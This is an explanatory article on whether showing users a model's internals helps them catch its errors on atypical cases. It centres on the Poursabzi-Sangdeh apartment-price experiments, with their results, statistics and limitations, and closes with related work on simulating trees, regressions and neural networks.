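# Transparent decision aids and human prediction on atypical cases

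## Decision aids, visible models and atypical cases

A decision aid is a model or rule that gives a person a prediction or recommendation and leaves the final judgement to them. Doctors, judges, lenders and employers use them. Many people who design or regulate these aids want users to see how the model works, partly because they hope this will help users catch its mistakes. Catching mistakes matters most in atypical cases, whose combination of features is rare or absent in the data used to build the model, because the model is more likely to be wrong and a person may be able to improve on its prediction.

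A model that prices apartments on the Upper West Side of New York adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracts $260,000. It prices a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms at $1,516,000, but would price the same apartment with one bathroom at $816,000. Few buyers would pay $700,000 for two extra bathrooms in a one-bedroom home, and recognizing that takes no training in property or statistics. A user who is shown the $350,000 weight can easily see where the error comes from.

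Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) built this model and invented this apartment for the experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which had 3,800 participants. They came up with the apartment by looking at the model's weights, which made it obvious that extra bathrooms would inflate the price. Seeing the weights therefore helped them anticipate the model's errors, but in three of the four experiments, participants who saw the weights corrected this price less than participants who saw only the output.

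### Terms and measures

Participants in the apartment experiments saw eight facts about each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, square footage, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. One version of the model used all eight as inputs, called features, and the other used only bathrooms and square footage.

People can see the internals of a clear model, such as the weight on each feature, but only the inputs and output of a black-box model. The difference is in the display, so the same formula can be clear to one user and a black box to another. In these experiments, people in the black-box groups saw the same eight facts and the same predicted price as everyone else, but not the weights.

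Three measures describe how a person uses such an aid. In these measures, m is the model's prediction, u_m is the person's guess of m, u_a is the person's own final prediction, and a is the true value.

- Simulation error is |m − u_m|, the gap between what the person thinks the model will predict and what it does predict.
- Deviation is |m − u_a|, the gap between the person's final prediction and the model's.
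- Prediction error is |a − u_a|, the gap between the person's final prediction and the truth.

Someone who sees the weights, does the sum for the three-bathroom apartment and guesses $1,500,000 has a simulation error of $16,000, compared with $616,000 for someone who sees no weights and guesses $900,000. The first person understands the formula better, but simulation error doesn't measure whether that person also thinks the apartment is worth $1.5 million.

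Deviation from a model's prediction is easy to misread, because a small deviation is good when the model is right and bad when it is wrong. In the experiments, the two-feature model priced a two-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment at $1,680,000, and it had sold for $1,700,000. The model priced a one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment at $1,190,000, but that one had sold for $649,000. A person who always guessed $30,000 below the model would be closer to the first sale price than someone who always guessed $280,000 below it, but further from the second.

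| Apartment | Model's prediction | Sale price | Person's final prediction | Deviation | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bedrooms, 2 bathrooms | $1,680,000 | $1,700,000 | $1,650,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| 2 bedrooms, 2 bathrooms | $1,680,000 | $1,700,000 | $1,400,000 | $280,000 | $300,000 |
| 1 bedroom, 2 bathrooms | $1,190,000 | $649,000 | $1,160,000 | $30,000 | $511,000 |
| 1 bedroom, 2 bathrooms | $1,190,000 | $649,000 | $910,000 | $280,000 | $261,000 |

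The person who stays close to the model does far better on the first apartment and far worse on the second. At zero deviation, a person's error equals the model's, |a − m|. Deviation also omits the direction of the change. Someone who raised the second price by $280,000 would have a prediction error of $821,000, but the same deviation as someone who lowered it by that much. For their last experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues switched to the signed difference u_a − m, which keeps the direction.

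Overreliance means following the model more than the available information justifies, and overcorrection means departing from it more than that information justifies. Both depend on what the person could have known at the time, not on how accurate the prediction turned out to be. Nobody sold the three-bathroom apartment, so there is no prediction error to measure. Researchers can measure only how far people move away from the model's price, and have to argue separately that this price is too high.

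### Four kinds of unusual case

People call a case "unusual" for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different response from the person holding the aid.

A model can be right about a rare case. In *Beyond Confidence*, Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023) call an input atypical when the training data contain few or no similar examples. A penguin, for example, is an atypical bird. For a model that sorts inputs into classes, they define atypicality as −max_y log P(x | y), so an input x is more atypical the less probable it is under the class y that makes it most probable. A price model has no classes, but the overall probability of the input, or its distance from the nearest training example, can measure atypicality instead. In the researchers' tests of image and text classifiers, accuracy fell as atypicality rose, and predictions on atypical inputs were more overconfident than predictions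 on typical inputs with the same stated confidence. These results are averages and may not hold for a particular case. Suppose 2,000-square-foot apartments with one bathroom are very rare. If buyers really do pay about $350,000 less for each missing bathroom they would have liked, the formula's $2,090,000 may be close, and a person who adjusts it because it looks odd will make it worse.

Other cases are out-of-distribution, meaning they come from outside the population that supplied the training data. The apartment model was built from sales on the Upper West Side between 2013 and 2015. A two-bedroom, one-bathroom apartment in Chicago looks ordinary on every feature, but those sales give no basis for pricing it. A case can also be odd without being out-of-distribution, like the one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms in the table, which came from the researchers' own data set. Yuksekgonul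 and colleagues also distinguish rare cases from out-of-distribution ones, since groups inside the training distribution can be rare. Some experiments build the distinction between cases inside and outside the training distribution into their design. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) scores people and models separately on 180 cases of each kind.

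In a broken-leg case, the person knows a decisive fact that the model leaves out. The name comes from an example in the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A sociologist has an equation that uses features such as age, academic field and introversion to predict whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and it gives a probability of 0.9. The family doctor then reports that the professor has just broken a leg, so a sensible sociologist would abandon that estimate. The professor's age and field may be ordinary, so checking the features against the training data would not reveal the problem. The equation has no term for fractures, which are probably too rare in any data set of cinema visits to estimate one.

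*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) models an algorithm that selects some features of a case and shows their values to a person, who may also have private information that the algorithm lacks. If that person is a perfect Bayesian, who weighs all evidence exactly as probability theory requires, private information can only lower their expected squared error. The designer's worst case is therefore a person with no private information, so a highlighting policy that is optimal for that person is also optimal for the worst case across all the kinds of private information people might have. The proof depends on the user giving private information its proper weight, so it does not cover people who give a minor detail too much weight, such as by treating a sprained ankle as a broken leg.

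Finally, some cases are hard for everyone. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe a picture that could be either a hog or a comic book. The training data contain plenty of similar pictures, and the model's low confidence correctly reflects a real ambiguity. Apartment prices can be hard to predict in the same way. A three-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment of 1,530 square feet in the test set sold for $2,530,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1,970,000. That error is slightly larger in dollars than the one for the one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment, and the eight-feature model's error was almost as large. The apartment may have had a fine view or a new kitchen, but none of the eight features would have warned a user. A large error therefore doesn't show that a case was atypical or that anyone could have caught the error.

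The categories overlap, as the three-bathroom apartment shows. Its combination of features is rare, but it also resembles a broken-leg case, because the two-feature model leaves out the number of bedrooms, which the user can see on the screen. The resemblance is weaker for the eight-feature model, which includes bedrooms. But that model only adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so it can't account for three bathrooms being too many for one bedroom, and it returns $1,475,960. With either model, the user can spot the problem from information on the screen, without any private knowledge.

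### What "interpretable" means

People often call a model interpretable when they can see and follow its workings. Designers commonly achieve this either by building a simple model, such as a point system short enough to memorise, or by adding an explanation after a complex model makes each prediction. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation adds legal pressure by requiring "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that algorithms make.

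Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues treat interpretability as a latent property that nobody can set or measure directly. Designers of a decision aid can change the number of features, the complexity of the model, the visibility of its internals or the layout of the screen. Researchers can then measure how well people predict the model's output, how closely they follow it, and whether they spot its errors. On this view, users' behaviour determines whether a model is interpretable, rather than the designer's sense that it looks simple.

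Calling a model "more interpretable" means little without naming the behaviour that is supposed to improve, because a single change may help one behaviour and leave another unchanged or harm it. For example, cutting a model from eight features to two should make its output easier to work out by hand, but whether it also makes errors easier to catch needs a separate test.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had already argued that "interpretability" stands for several ideas. People ask for it because they want grounds for trust, clues about causes, assurance that a model will still work when conditions change, useful information for a human decision-maker, or a check that decisions are fair and ethical. A model can meet one of these aims without meeting another. For example, a judge may be able to confirm that a bail model doesn't use race, while its mistakes still go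 unnoticed. Evidence that visible weights don't help people catch errors would count against one reason for showing them, but not against the fairness reason.

Lipton also separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from after-the-fact explanations, which may help a user without revealing the mechanism. The strictest form of transparency is simulatability, which means that a person could take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The two-feature apartment model easily meets this standard, but a linear model with hundreds of features would not, so Lipton denies that linear models are inherently interpretable. Even a short list of weights can be misleading. Lipton notes that the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weakened immunity.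 Similarly, the eight-feature apartment model gives the total number of rooms a negative weight to offset what bedrooms and bathrooms already contribute, and a user could easily take that for a mistake.

### The argument for transparency

The best-known example of why people want to see inside a model comes from work by Caruana and colleagues, which Lipton cites. A model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals had treated patients with asthma more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that lowered their risk. A doctor who could see that asthma lowered the score would have an obvious reason to object, but might never suspect the problem from the score alone.

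To get from examples like that to a general policy of showing people the model, one needs an argument of roughly this form:

1. People who see the model can work out what it will do.
2. They notice when a case does not suit it.
3. Seeing the model leaves their confidence in it sound.
4. They then correct its prediction by about the right amount.

If all four hold, people with a clear model should make better predictions on atypical cases than people who see only its output. But a black-box user of the apartment model also sees one bedroom, three bathrooms and a price of about $1.5 million, and may well think the price absurd. For the argument to work, seeing the weights must help people beyond seeing the apartment's features and the price.

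For the three-bathroom apartment, the first premise requires a user to see that bathrooms alone contribute $1,050,000. Simulation error tests this directly. The second requires the user to notice the mismatch between bathrooms and bedrooms among everything else on the screen. In the third premise, sound confidence means confidence that is high where the model is accurate and low where it isn't. A user might instead follow the arithmetic, find each step reasonable, and become more willing to accept the total.

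The fourth premise concerns size, and seeing the model's weights helps here. The model priced the real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms at $1,190,000. A user who decides that the second bathroom adds nothing can subtract the exact amount the model added for it, $350,000, to get $840,000. That is still $191,000 above the sale price, but the correction removes almost two-thirds of the error. A user without the weights would have to guess how much to subtract.

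A researcher can't tell from deviation alone which of the last three premises has failed. A user who stays too close to the model's price may have missed the odd layout, seen it but trusted the formula anyway, or lowered the price too little. An alert about the layout would help the first of these users but might not help the other two.

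## The apartment-price experiments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues circulated their first results in 2018 and published all four experiments in 2021 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. Experiments 1 and 2 share a design and are the most relevant to whether people correct a model better when they can see inside it. Experiments 3 and 4 changed the procedure and are more relevant to whether people notice that an apartment is unusual.

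### How the experiments worked

The 1,250 participants in Experiment 1 estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side had sold for. The researchers recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs, and accepted only people in the United States whose past work had an approval rating above 97%. Everyone received $2.50, regardless of how accurate their estimates were.

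The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five groups. Four groups had a model to help them, in a 2 × 2 design. The model used either two features or all eight, and people either saw its weights or didn't. The fifth group had no model and served as a baseline.

All participants read instructions. For the groups that would see the model's weights, these described the model in simple English. Participants then had to state correctly how many features the model used before they could continue.

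Participants started with ten training apartments. Those with a model saw its prediction, gave their own estimate and then learned the sale price, while the baseline group did the same without a prediction. Training gave participants a sense of local prices and, if they had a model, of how wrong it could be. For example, its prediction was about half a million dollars too low for one three-bedroom apartment and about $250,000 too high for one two-bedroom apartment.

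Participants then saw twelve test apartments without sale prices. For each one, people with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and rated their confidence in it, and finally estimated the sale price themselves. The first ten apartments had ordinary layouts and came in random order. The researchers put the atypical ones last, as apartments 11 and 12, because earlier research had found that people trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake, and they didn't want an absurd prediction to change how people treated the ordinary apartments.

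### Why every group saw the same prices

A simple model with visible weights and a complicated black-box model usually make different predictions. If people do better with one of them, the reason may be its accuracy rather than its display. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues removed this problem by making the two models agree. They fitted the two-feature model first, kept its weights and its $260,000 deduction in the eight-feature model, and fitted only the six remaining weights. Each model explains 82% of the variance in sale prices. The researchers also rounded every displayed prediction to the nearest $100,000 and chose ordinary apartments for which the two rounded predictions matched.

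All four groups with a model saw the same predicted price for each of the ten ordinary apartments and for apartment 12. Random assignment made the groups similar in other respects, so any difference between them too large to be chance must come from how the researchers presented the model.

The comparison between two and eight features is harder to interpret than the comparison between visible and hidden weights. Someone using the two-feature model has six facts about the apartment that the model doesn't use, while someone using the eight-feature model has none. A difference between these people could come from the extra information or from the amount of material on the screen. The comparison between visible and hidden weights avoids this problem because the researchers could make it within each version of the model.

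The ten ordinary test apartments also had to represent the model's usual mistakes. The researchers drew 5,000 random sets of ten apartments, calculated the average pattern of errors across the sets, and picked apartments to match it. The target errors ranged from $500,000 too low to $300,000 too high, with two of the ten predictions about right. "Typical" refers to the apartments' layout and doesn't mean the model priced them well. For example, it overpriced an ordinary two-bedroom, one-bathroom test apartment by $331,000.

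### What the formula does to an odd apartment

The two-feature formula estimates an apartment's price as $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000. Its estimates for three of the test apartments are as follows.

| | Apartment 8 | Apartment 11 | Apartment 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bathrooms | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Square feet | 1,240 | 750 | 726 |
| Added for bathrooms | $700,000 | $700,000 | $1,050,000 |
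| Added for square feet | $1,240,000 | $750,000 | $726,000 |
| Deducted | $260,000 | $260,000 | $260,000 |
| Two-feature prediction | $1,680,000 | $1,190,000 | $1,516,000 |
| Eight-feature prediction | $1,685,340 | $1,099,550 | $1,475,960 |
| Sale price | $1,700,000 | $649,000 | None (invented) |

The two-feature model's prediction is $20,000 too low for apartment 8 and $541,000 too high for apartment 11. Both apartments have two bathrooms, so the formula adds $700,000 for bathrooms to each, and its predictions differ by $490,000 solely because of floor space. The sale prices differed by $1,051,000. Buyers evidently paid far less for a second bathroom in a small one-bedroom apartment than in a larger two-bedroom one, or cared about something the formula omits.

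Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the error to the models ignoring the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. The apartments in the experiment suggest why the bathroom weight is so large. Among the twenty ordinary training and test apartments, every one-bedroom has one bathroom, and only apartments with two or three bedrooms have a second bathroom. If the rest of the sales data are similar, the regression had few examples of a second bathroom without a second bedroom. The $350,000 weight probably includes part of what buyers pay for a larger and better home, and the formula adds it for every bathroom, whatever else the apartment has.

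The researchers wanted two real apartments with odd layouts that both versions of the model overpriced by the same large amount, but their data contained none. Each of the two apartments they used instead was suitable for only some of the measurements. Apartment 11 has a sale price, so they could measure how accurate people were. But the two-feature groups saw a prediction of $1.2 million and the eight-feature groups saw $1.1 million, so comparing deviation between those groups means little. For apartment 12, everyone saw a prediction of $1.5 million, so the researchers could compare deviation across all four groups, but not accuracy.

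### Results on ordinary apartments

The researchers pre-registered their hypotheses, recording them publicly before collecting data. One was that, on ordinary apartments, people with the clear two-feature model would stay closer to their model's predictions than people with the black-box eight-feature model would to theirs. Staying close would have helped, because on average the model was more accurate than the people using it.

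Experiment 2 repeated the test with 750 new people to check whether New York prices had confused the first group. The researchers divided prices and maintenance fees by ten, which brought them near the US median, and adjusted the formula to match. A bathroom now added $35,000 to the predicted price, and the two-feature model predicted $151,600 for apartment 12. The only other change was to the description of the neighbourhood.

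These are the averages for the ten ordinary apartments in both experiments.

| Group | People (Exp. 1) | Deviation (Exp. 1) | Prediction error (Exp. 1) | People (Exp. 2) | Deviation (Exp. 2) | Prediction error (Exp. 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, two features (CLEAR-2) | 248 | $155,000 | $233,000 | 150 | $14,000 | $22,000 |
| Clear, eight features (CLEAR-8) | 247 | $164,000 | $248,000 | 150 | $16,000 | $26,000 |
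| Black box, two features (BB-2) | 247 | $144,000 | $232,000 | 147 | $14,000 | $23,000 |
| Black box, eight features (BB-8) | 256 | $151,000 | $234,000 | 151 | $14,000 | $23,000 |
| No model | 252 | n/a | $331,000 | 152 | n/a | $31,000 |

Neither experiment supported the hypothesis. In Experiment 1, the CLEAR-2 group deviated from the model by about $4,000 more than the BB-8 group, a difference well within what chance could produce (t(994) = 0.67, p = 0.5). Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the display had no effect. Experiment 2 also found no significant difference (t(594) = 0.49, p = 0.626). The researchers chose a sample size for Experiment 1 that gave an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference, so they would probably have detected a benefit that large.

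The paper's text reports no significant differences in how closely the four groups followed the model in Experiment 1, but an appendix table shows a small one. Across both versions of the model, people who saw the weights deviated about $12,000 more from its predictions than people who didn't (F(1, 994) = 5.83, p = 0.016). The same comparison narrowly missed significance at the 0.05 level in Experiment 2 (p = 0.069), and the difference was in the opposite direction in Experiment 3. A difference this small and inconsistent is weak evidence on its own, but it does count against the idea that visible weights generally make people follow a model more closely.

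People with any version of the model predicted prices more accurately than people without one. In Experiment 1, the four groups with a model had an average error of about $237,000, compared with $331,000 for the baseline group (t(1245) = 15.28, p < 0.001). The advantage also appeared in Experiment 2 (t(745) = 10.62, p < 0.001).

Even so, people would have done better on average by using the model's predictions unchanged. Someone who copied the model's rounded price for each of the ten apartments in Experiment 1 would have had an average error of $165,000, based on the sale prices in the appendix. People with a model therefore got a little over half of the improvement it could have given them. Their estimates typically differed from its price by about $150,000.

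### Results on atypical apartments

For the atypical apartments, the researchers predicted only that the four groups would differ. They reasoned that understanding a formula might help people spot its mistakes, but might also lead them to follow it more closely. They suspected that visible weights would help.

For apartment 12 the opposite happened. In Experiment 1, the model predicted $1.5 million. The groups that saw its weights gave an average price of about $1.43 million, while the black-box groups gave about $1.3 million, nearly three times as far below the prediction. This difference in deviation was statistically significant (F(1, 994) = 8.81, p = 0.003).

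The lower answers for apartment 12 were probably better. Apartment 11 is slightly larger, has one bathroom fewer and sold for $649,000. A third bathroom might add something to the price, but hardly enough to double it. The black-box groups' answers were probably far too high as well, so their correction was better but still too small.

Before Experiment 2, the researchers replaced their open hypothesis with a testable prediction based on an earlier surprising result. They expected people who saw the model's weights to correct it less, especially on the more unusual apartment. This held for apartment 12, where people with clear models predicted about $140,000 on average and people with black-box models predicted about $127,000 (t(594) = −4.16, p < 0.001 for deviation).

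The effect is small compared with the differences between individuals. Going by the figures in the appendix, whether people saw the weights accounts for just under 1% of the variation in deviation on apartment 12 in Experiment 1, and about 3% in Experiment 2. Many people who saw the weights must have corrected more than many who didn't. A designer can't expect hiding the weights to make a particular careless user careful, but a shift in the average still matters if thousands of people use the same aid.

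Apartment 11 gives weaker evidence. In Experiment 1, the four groups did not differ significantly in deviation (F(3, 994) = 1.03, p = 0.379). In Experiment 2, the clear groups again stayed closer to the model, but the difference was not significant (t(594) = −1.82, p = 0.069). The researchers suggest that the layout may not have been unusual enough. That fits their prediction of a stronger effect on more unusual apartments, but they report no test of whether the effect was larger for apartment 12 than for apartment 11, and a significant result for only one of them doesn't establish that it was.

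The results for apartment 11 clearly show that having a model can make people less accurate. People with a model were more accurate than the model, so they corrected it somewhat. But they were less accurate than the baseline group, who had seen no prediction (t(1245) = −7.99 in Experiment 1 and t(745) = −6.41 in Experiment 2, both with p < 0.001). The baseline group also gave lower prices for both atypical apartments in Experiment 1. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect anchoring, the tendency of people to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen. Anchoring would help on an ordinary apartment, where the model's prediction is usually good.

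### A result that needs checking

One statistic from Experiment 1 is hard to fit with the others. On apartment 11, people who saw the weights were reportedly much less accurate than people who didn't (F(1, 994) = 31.98, p < 0.001). But for the same people and apartment, deviation did not differ significantly between the clear and black-box groups (F = 1.38, p = 0.24).

These results can both be true only if many people answered outside the range between the sale price and the model's price. Inside that range, each dollar further from the model's price is a dollar closer to the sale price, so tests on deviation and prediction error should give almost the same result. Outside it, the results can differ, because deviation counts a move above the model's price the same as a move below it. If visible weights led more people to go above the model's price, predictions would be less accurate, but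 deviation might not change at all.

A fair number of people seem to have answered above the model's price. On apartment 12 in Experiment 1, the average prices of the clear and black-box groups were more than $100,000 apart, but the sums of squares in the appendix imply a gap of only about $37,000 in average deviation from the model's price. The two gaps would have been equal if everyone had answered at or below that price. The signed differences in Experiment 4 avoid this problem because they distinguish answers above the model's price from answers below it.

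That makes the reported figure possible, but it still looks too large. It is more than three times the F value for deviation on apartment 12 in the same experiment, although apartment 11 is less unusual. Experiment 2 found a much smaller effect on accuracy for apartment 11 (F(1, 594) = 7.16, p = 0.008), and its smaller sample explains only part of the drop. The appendix doesn't settle the question, because its tables of test results for apartment 11 cover deviation but not prediction error.

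Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues have published the data and code needed to reproduce all their figures and tests, so anyone can recalculate this number. Until someone does, apartment 12 is better evidence for the claim that visible weights reduce correction, and the accuracy result from Experiment 2 gives that claim some support.

### Visible weights and too many weights

The experiments don't show that people did worst on unusual cases when they saw a complex transparent model. Summaries of this work often make a claim like this by combining two separate findings.

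On the atypical apartments, the harm came mainly from seeing the model's weights. The number of features did not significantly affect deviation on apartment 12 in Experiment 1 (F = 1.13, p = 0.29). It had a small effect in Experiment 2 (F = 4.05, p = 0.045), where visibility had a far stronger one (F = 17.53, p < 0.001). Experiment 4, which used only the two-feature model, also found less correction among people who saw the weights. These results therefore give designers no reason to think that cutting the display from eight weights to two would solve the problem.

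For ordinary apartments, people who saw all eight weights of the eight-feature model (the CLEAR-8 group) made the least accurate predictions in both experiments. The researchers hadn't predicted this but noticed it in their graphs. They then compared the CLEAR-8 group with the other three groups using a statistical model (t(994) = 2.68, p = 0.007 in Experiment 1 and t(594) = 4.78, p < 0.001 in Experiment 2).

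Testing a group because it came last makes a chance result look more impressive than it is, since any of the four could have come last. A strict correction multiplies the p-value by four, which gives 0.028 for Experiment 1. That is still significant at the 5% level, and the same group came last again among new participants, so the result is probably real. It is also small, as the largest gap in average error between any two groups with a model was about $16,000 in Experiment 1, or roughly 1% of the average sale price, and $4,000 in Experiment 2, or roughly 3%.

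The two findings involve opposite behaviour. On ordinary apartments, the CLEAR-8 group strayed further from the model's predictions than the other groups did (p = 0.018 and p = 0.012), and lost accuracy because the model was usually more accurate than they were. On apartment 12, people who saw the weights stayed too close to the model's prediction. The claim that transparency makes people trust the model too much would explain the second finding but contradicts the first.

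The researchers favour the explanation that a screen full of numbers distracts people from the apartment itself, which could account for both results. Distracted people may overlook three bathrooms in one case and depart from a good prediction in another. But with the ordinary apartments, people who saw the eight-feature model's negative weight for total rooms may instead have taken it for a mistake, decided that the model was unreliable and adjusted its predictions for that reason. Experiments 1 and 2 can't distinguish distraction from misplaced doubt, because the researchers didn't record what people looked at or ask them to explain their answers.

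### How far the evidence reaches

The experiments had many participants but very few atypical apartments. With 2,000 people tested, the result for apartment 12 is unlikely to be due to who happened to take part. But the experiments can't show that the result would hold for other atypical apartments, because nearly all the evidence on correction comes from one invented apartment and one real one. Both have one bedroom and unusually many bathrooms, so they test only one kind of mistake.

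The model also overprices both of them. If visible weights nudged people towards higher prices whenever an apartment had several bathrooms, the result would look exactly like a failure to catch errors. Neither experiment included an odd apartment that the model prices too low, which would help separate the two explanations. People who fail to correct the model should price such an apartment too low as well, whereas people who generally price high should appear to catch the mistake.

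Another difficulty is that apartments 11 and 12 always came last, after twenty ordinary apartments, when people may have been tired or settled into a routine. Order alone can't explain the difference between the clear and black-box groups, since both saw the apartments in the same positions. But people who had been reading weights for twenty apartments may have tired sooner or become more used to trusting the sum. Someone who saw apartment 12 first might look at it more carefully.

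The procedure also required people to guess the model's prediction before they saw it, which few real decision aids do. Their guess stayed on the screen while they gave their final price. People who could see the two-feature formula guessed more accurately, which on apartment 12 meant guessing higher, and that alone could have raised their final prices.

Participants were laypeople who earned $2.50 regardless of their answers. An estate agent knows what a third bathroom is worth in a small apartment and might immediately object to the $350,000 weight. Someone spending their own money would probably also take more care. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that other users, tasks and kinds of model might give different results, and mention medical diagnosis, credit, bail and hiring among the settings still to test. Both versions of their model were linear regressions, whose weights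 are among the easiest model internals to interpret.

Despite these limits, the experiments refute the claim that showing people a model always helps them catch its mistakes. One well-tested exception is enough to do that, and apartment 12 provides it twice. But two apartments are far too few to predict how visible weights will affect a radiologist, a loan officer, or even a New Yorker looking at an apartment with no bathroom.

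## Can people work out what a visible model will predict?

The argument for transparency rests on the assumption that people who see a model can work out what it will predict. Researchers call this mental simulation. A person applies the model's rule to the features of a case to make a prediction before seeing the model's own. Some people go through every step and others make a rough guess. Simulation error measures how far their prediction is from the model's.

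### The sum by hand

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed adjustment. With k features, that takes k multiplications and k additions or subtractions, so the two-feature apartment model needs four steps and the eight-feature model needs sixteen.

Most adults could calculate the two-feature model's prediction for the three-bathroom apartment, $1,516,000, with a pencil. It takes two multiplications, an addition and a subtraction. The eight-feature sum for the same apartment is much harder. Its weights can be worked out from the features and predictions that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues list for their apartments.

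| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms | 3 | $350,000 | $1,050,000 |
| Square feet | 726 | $1,000 | $726,000 |
| Bedrooms | 1 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Total rooms | 4 | −$25,000 | −$100,000 |
| Days on the market | 17 | −$200 | −$3,400 |
| Maintenance fee | $444 | −$110 per dollar | −$48,840 |
| Miles to the subway | 0.121 | $100,000 | $12,100 |
| Miles to a school | 0.101 | $100,000 | $10,100 |
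| Fixed adjustment | | | −$260,000 |
| Prediction | | | $1,475,960 |

Working through the six additional features changes the answer very little. Together, they lower this apartment's predicted price by $40,040. Across the ten ordinary test apartments, an estimate based only on bathrooms and square footage would have differed from the eight-feature model's prediction by about $32,000 on average. The researchers had designed the two models to make similar predictions, but participants would have had to work out from the weights that they could ignore the other six features.

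Some of the weights also look wrong. For example, the weight on total rooms is negative, which offsets what the model already adds for bedrooms and bathrooms. Someone who took the minus sign for a mistake and added $100,000 for the four rooms, instead of subtracting it, would end up $200,000 too high. The model also adds money for being further from the subway, which few buyers would expect. However, the amounts were small, and every apartment in the experiments was within a quarter of a mile of a station.

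### How close people came

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report these average simulation errors for the ten ordinary apartments in Experiment 1 and in Experiment 2, where prices were a tenth as high.

| Group | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, two features (CLEAR-2) | $132,000 | $12,000 |
| Black box, two features (BB-2) | $206,000 | $20,000 |
| Black box, eight features (BB-8) | $239,000 | $22,000 |
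| Clear, eight features (CLEAR-8) | $261,000 | $26,000 |

As the researchers had predicted, the CLEAR-2 group did best (t(994) = −12.06 in Experiment 1 and t(594) = −10.41 in Experiment 2, both p < 0.001). This group's error was more than a third smaller than that of people who used the same model without seeing its weights. The first premise therefore holds for a very simple model.

Even this group was far from exact. The screen showed predictions to the nearest $100,000, so someone who did the four-step sum correctly without rounding the answer would have had an average error of about $27,000. The group's average error was almost five times that. Many people must have estimated or made mistakes, although the average can't show whether most were slightly wrong or a few were very wrong.

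People shown the eight-feature model's weights (CLEAR-8) were worse at working out what their model would predict than the other three groups combined (t(994) = 7.96 and t(594) = 7.23, both with p < 0.001). That comparison exaggerates the harm from showing the weights, because the other three groups include CLEAR-2, which did unusually well. The relevant comparison for a designer deciding whether to display eight weights is between CLEAR-8 and BB-8, which had the same model without the weights. The gap between those two groups was only $22,000 in Experiment 1 and $4,000 in Experiment 2.

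The paper gives no separate test for that pair, but its other statistics imply a gap of about two standard errors in Experiment 1 and about three in Experiment 2. Two standard errors is roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance, so seeing eight weights probably made people slightly worse at predicting the model, and there is no sign that it helped. There is much clearer evidence that the effect of showing the weights depended on how many the model had (F(1, 994) = 41.48 and F(1, 594) = 43.14 for the interaction).

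Seeing examples may explain why people could predict the formula better without seeing it, though this remains a conjecture. The black-box groups had seen the model's predictions for ten training apartments, and saw another after each guess, so they could remember a similar apartment and guess a similar price without doing any arithmetic. People shown the eight weights may have tried to work out the sum and made mistakes, or given up halfway.

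Knowing which features the model used seems to have helped people even when they couldn't see the weights. In Experiment 1, the BB-2 group's error was $33,000 lower than the BB-8 group's, although both groups saw the same eight facts and the same predictions. A short list of the features a model uses may therefore give users part of the benefit of a formula, with much less to read.

### When the formula becomes a person's own estimate

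People can also learn a visible formula without trying to. The evidence comes from a pilot for Experiment 3, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed to measure how far a model's prediction moves people from their own first estimate. Participants estimated an apartment's price, saw the model and its prediction, and then revised their estimate before going on to the next apartment.

The researchers expected first estimates to be the same in every group, since nobody had yet seen the model's prediction for that apartment. Instead, the CLEAR-2 group's first estimates were closer to the model's predictions than the other groups' were (t(239) = −3.42, p < 0.001). The researchers suspect that these people had learned the model's rates of $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot from earlier apartments. They seem to have partly used this formula even though the question asked for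 their own view of what the apartment was worth.

This is an advantage on ordinary apartments, because the model was more accurate than the people using it. Someone who has memorised a good rule can also apply it without a computer. But on the three-bathroom apartment, someone using the memorised rule would come up with about $1.5 million as their own estimate. The model's prediction would then appear to confirm it, when the two agree only because they come from the same formula.

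The result comes from one small pilot, and the researchers treated it mainly as a threat to their measurements. In the full Experiment 3, they collected first estimates for all twelve apartments before mentioning the model. That avoided the problem in the experiment, but a person who uses the aid every day has already seen its weights before estimating a new price.

### Trees, rules and networks

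Both apartment models were linear, and working out the output of other kinds of model takes different steps. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) compared three kinds. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, such as whether a number is above a threshold. Logistic regression adds up weighted features, as the apartment models do, and turns the total into a probability. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums. People tried to work out each model's output for a given input. They also tried to answer the study's "what if" questions, about the output after a change to that input.

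| Model | Correct simulations (of 930) | Correct "what if" answers (of 930) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) |

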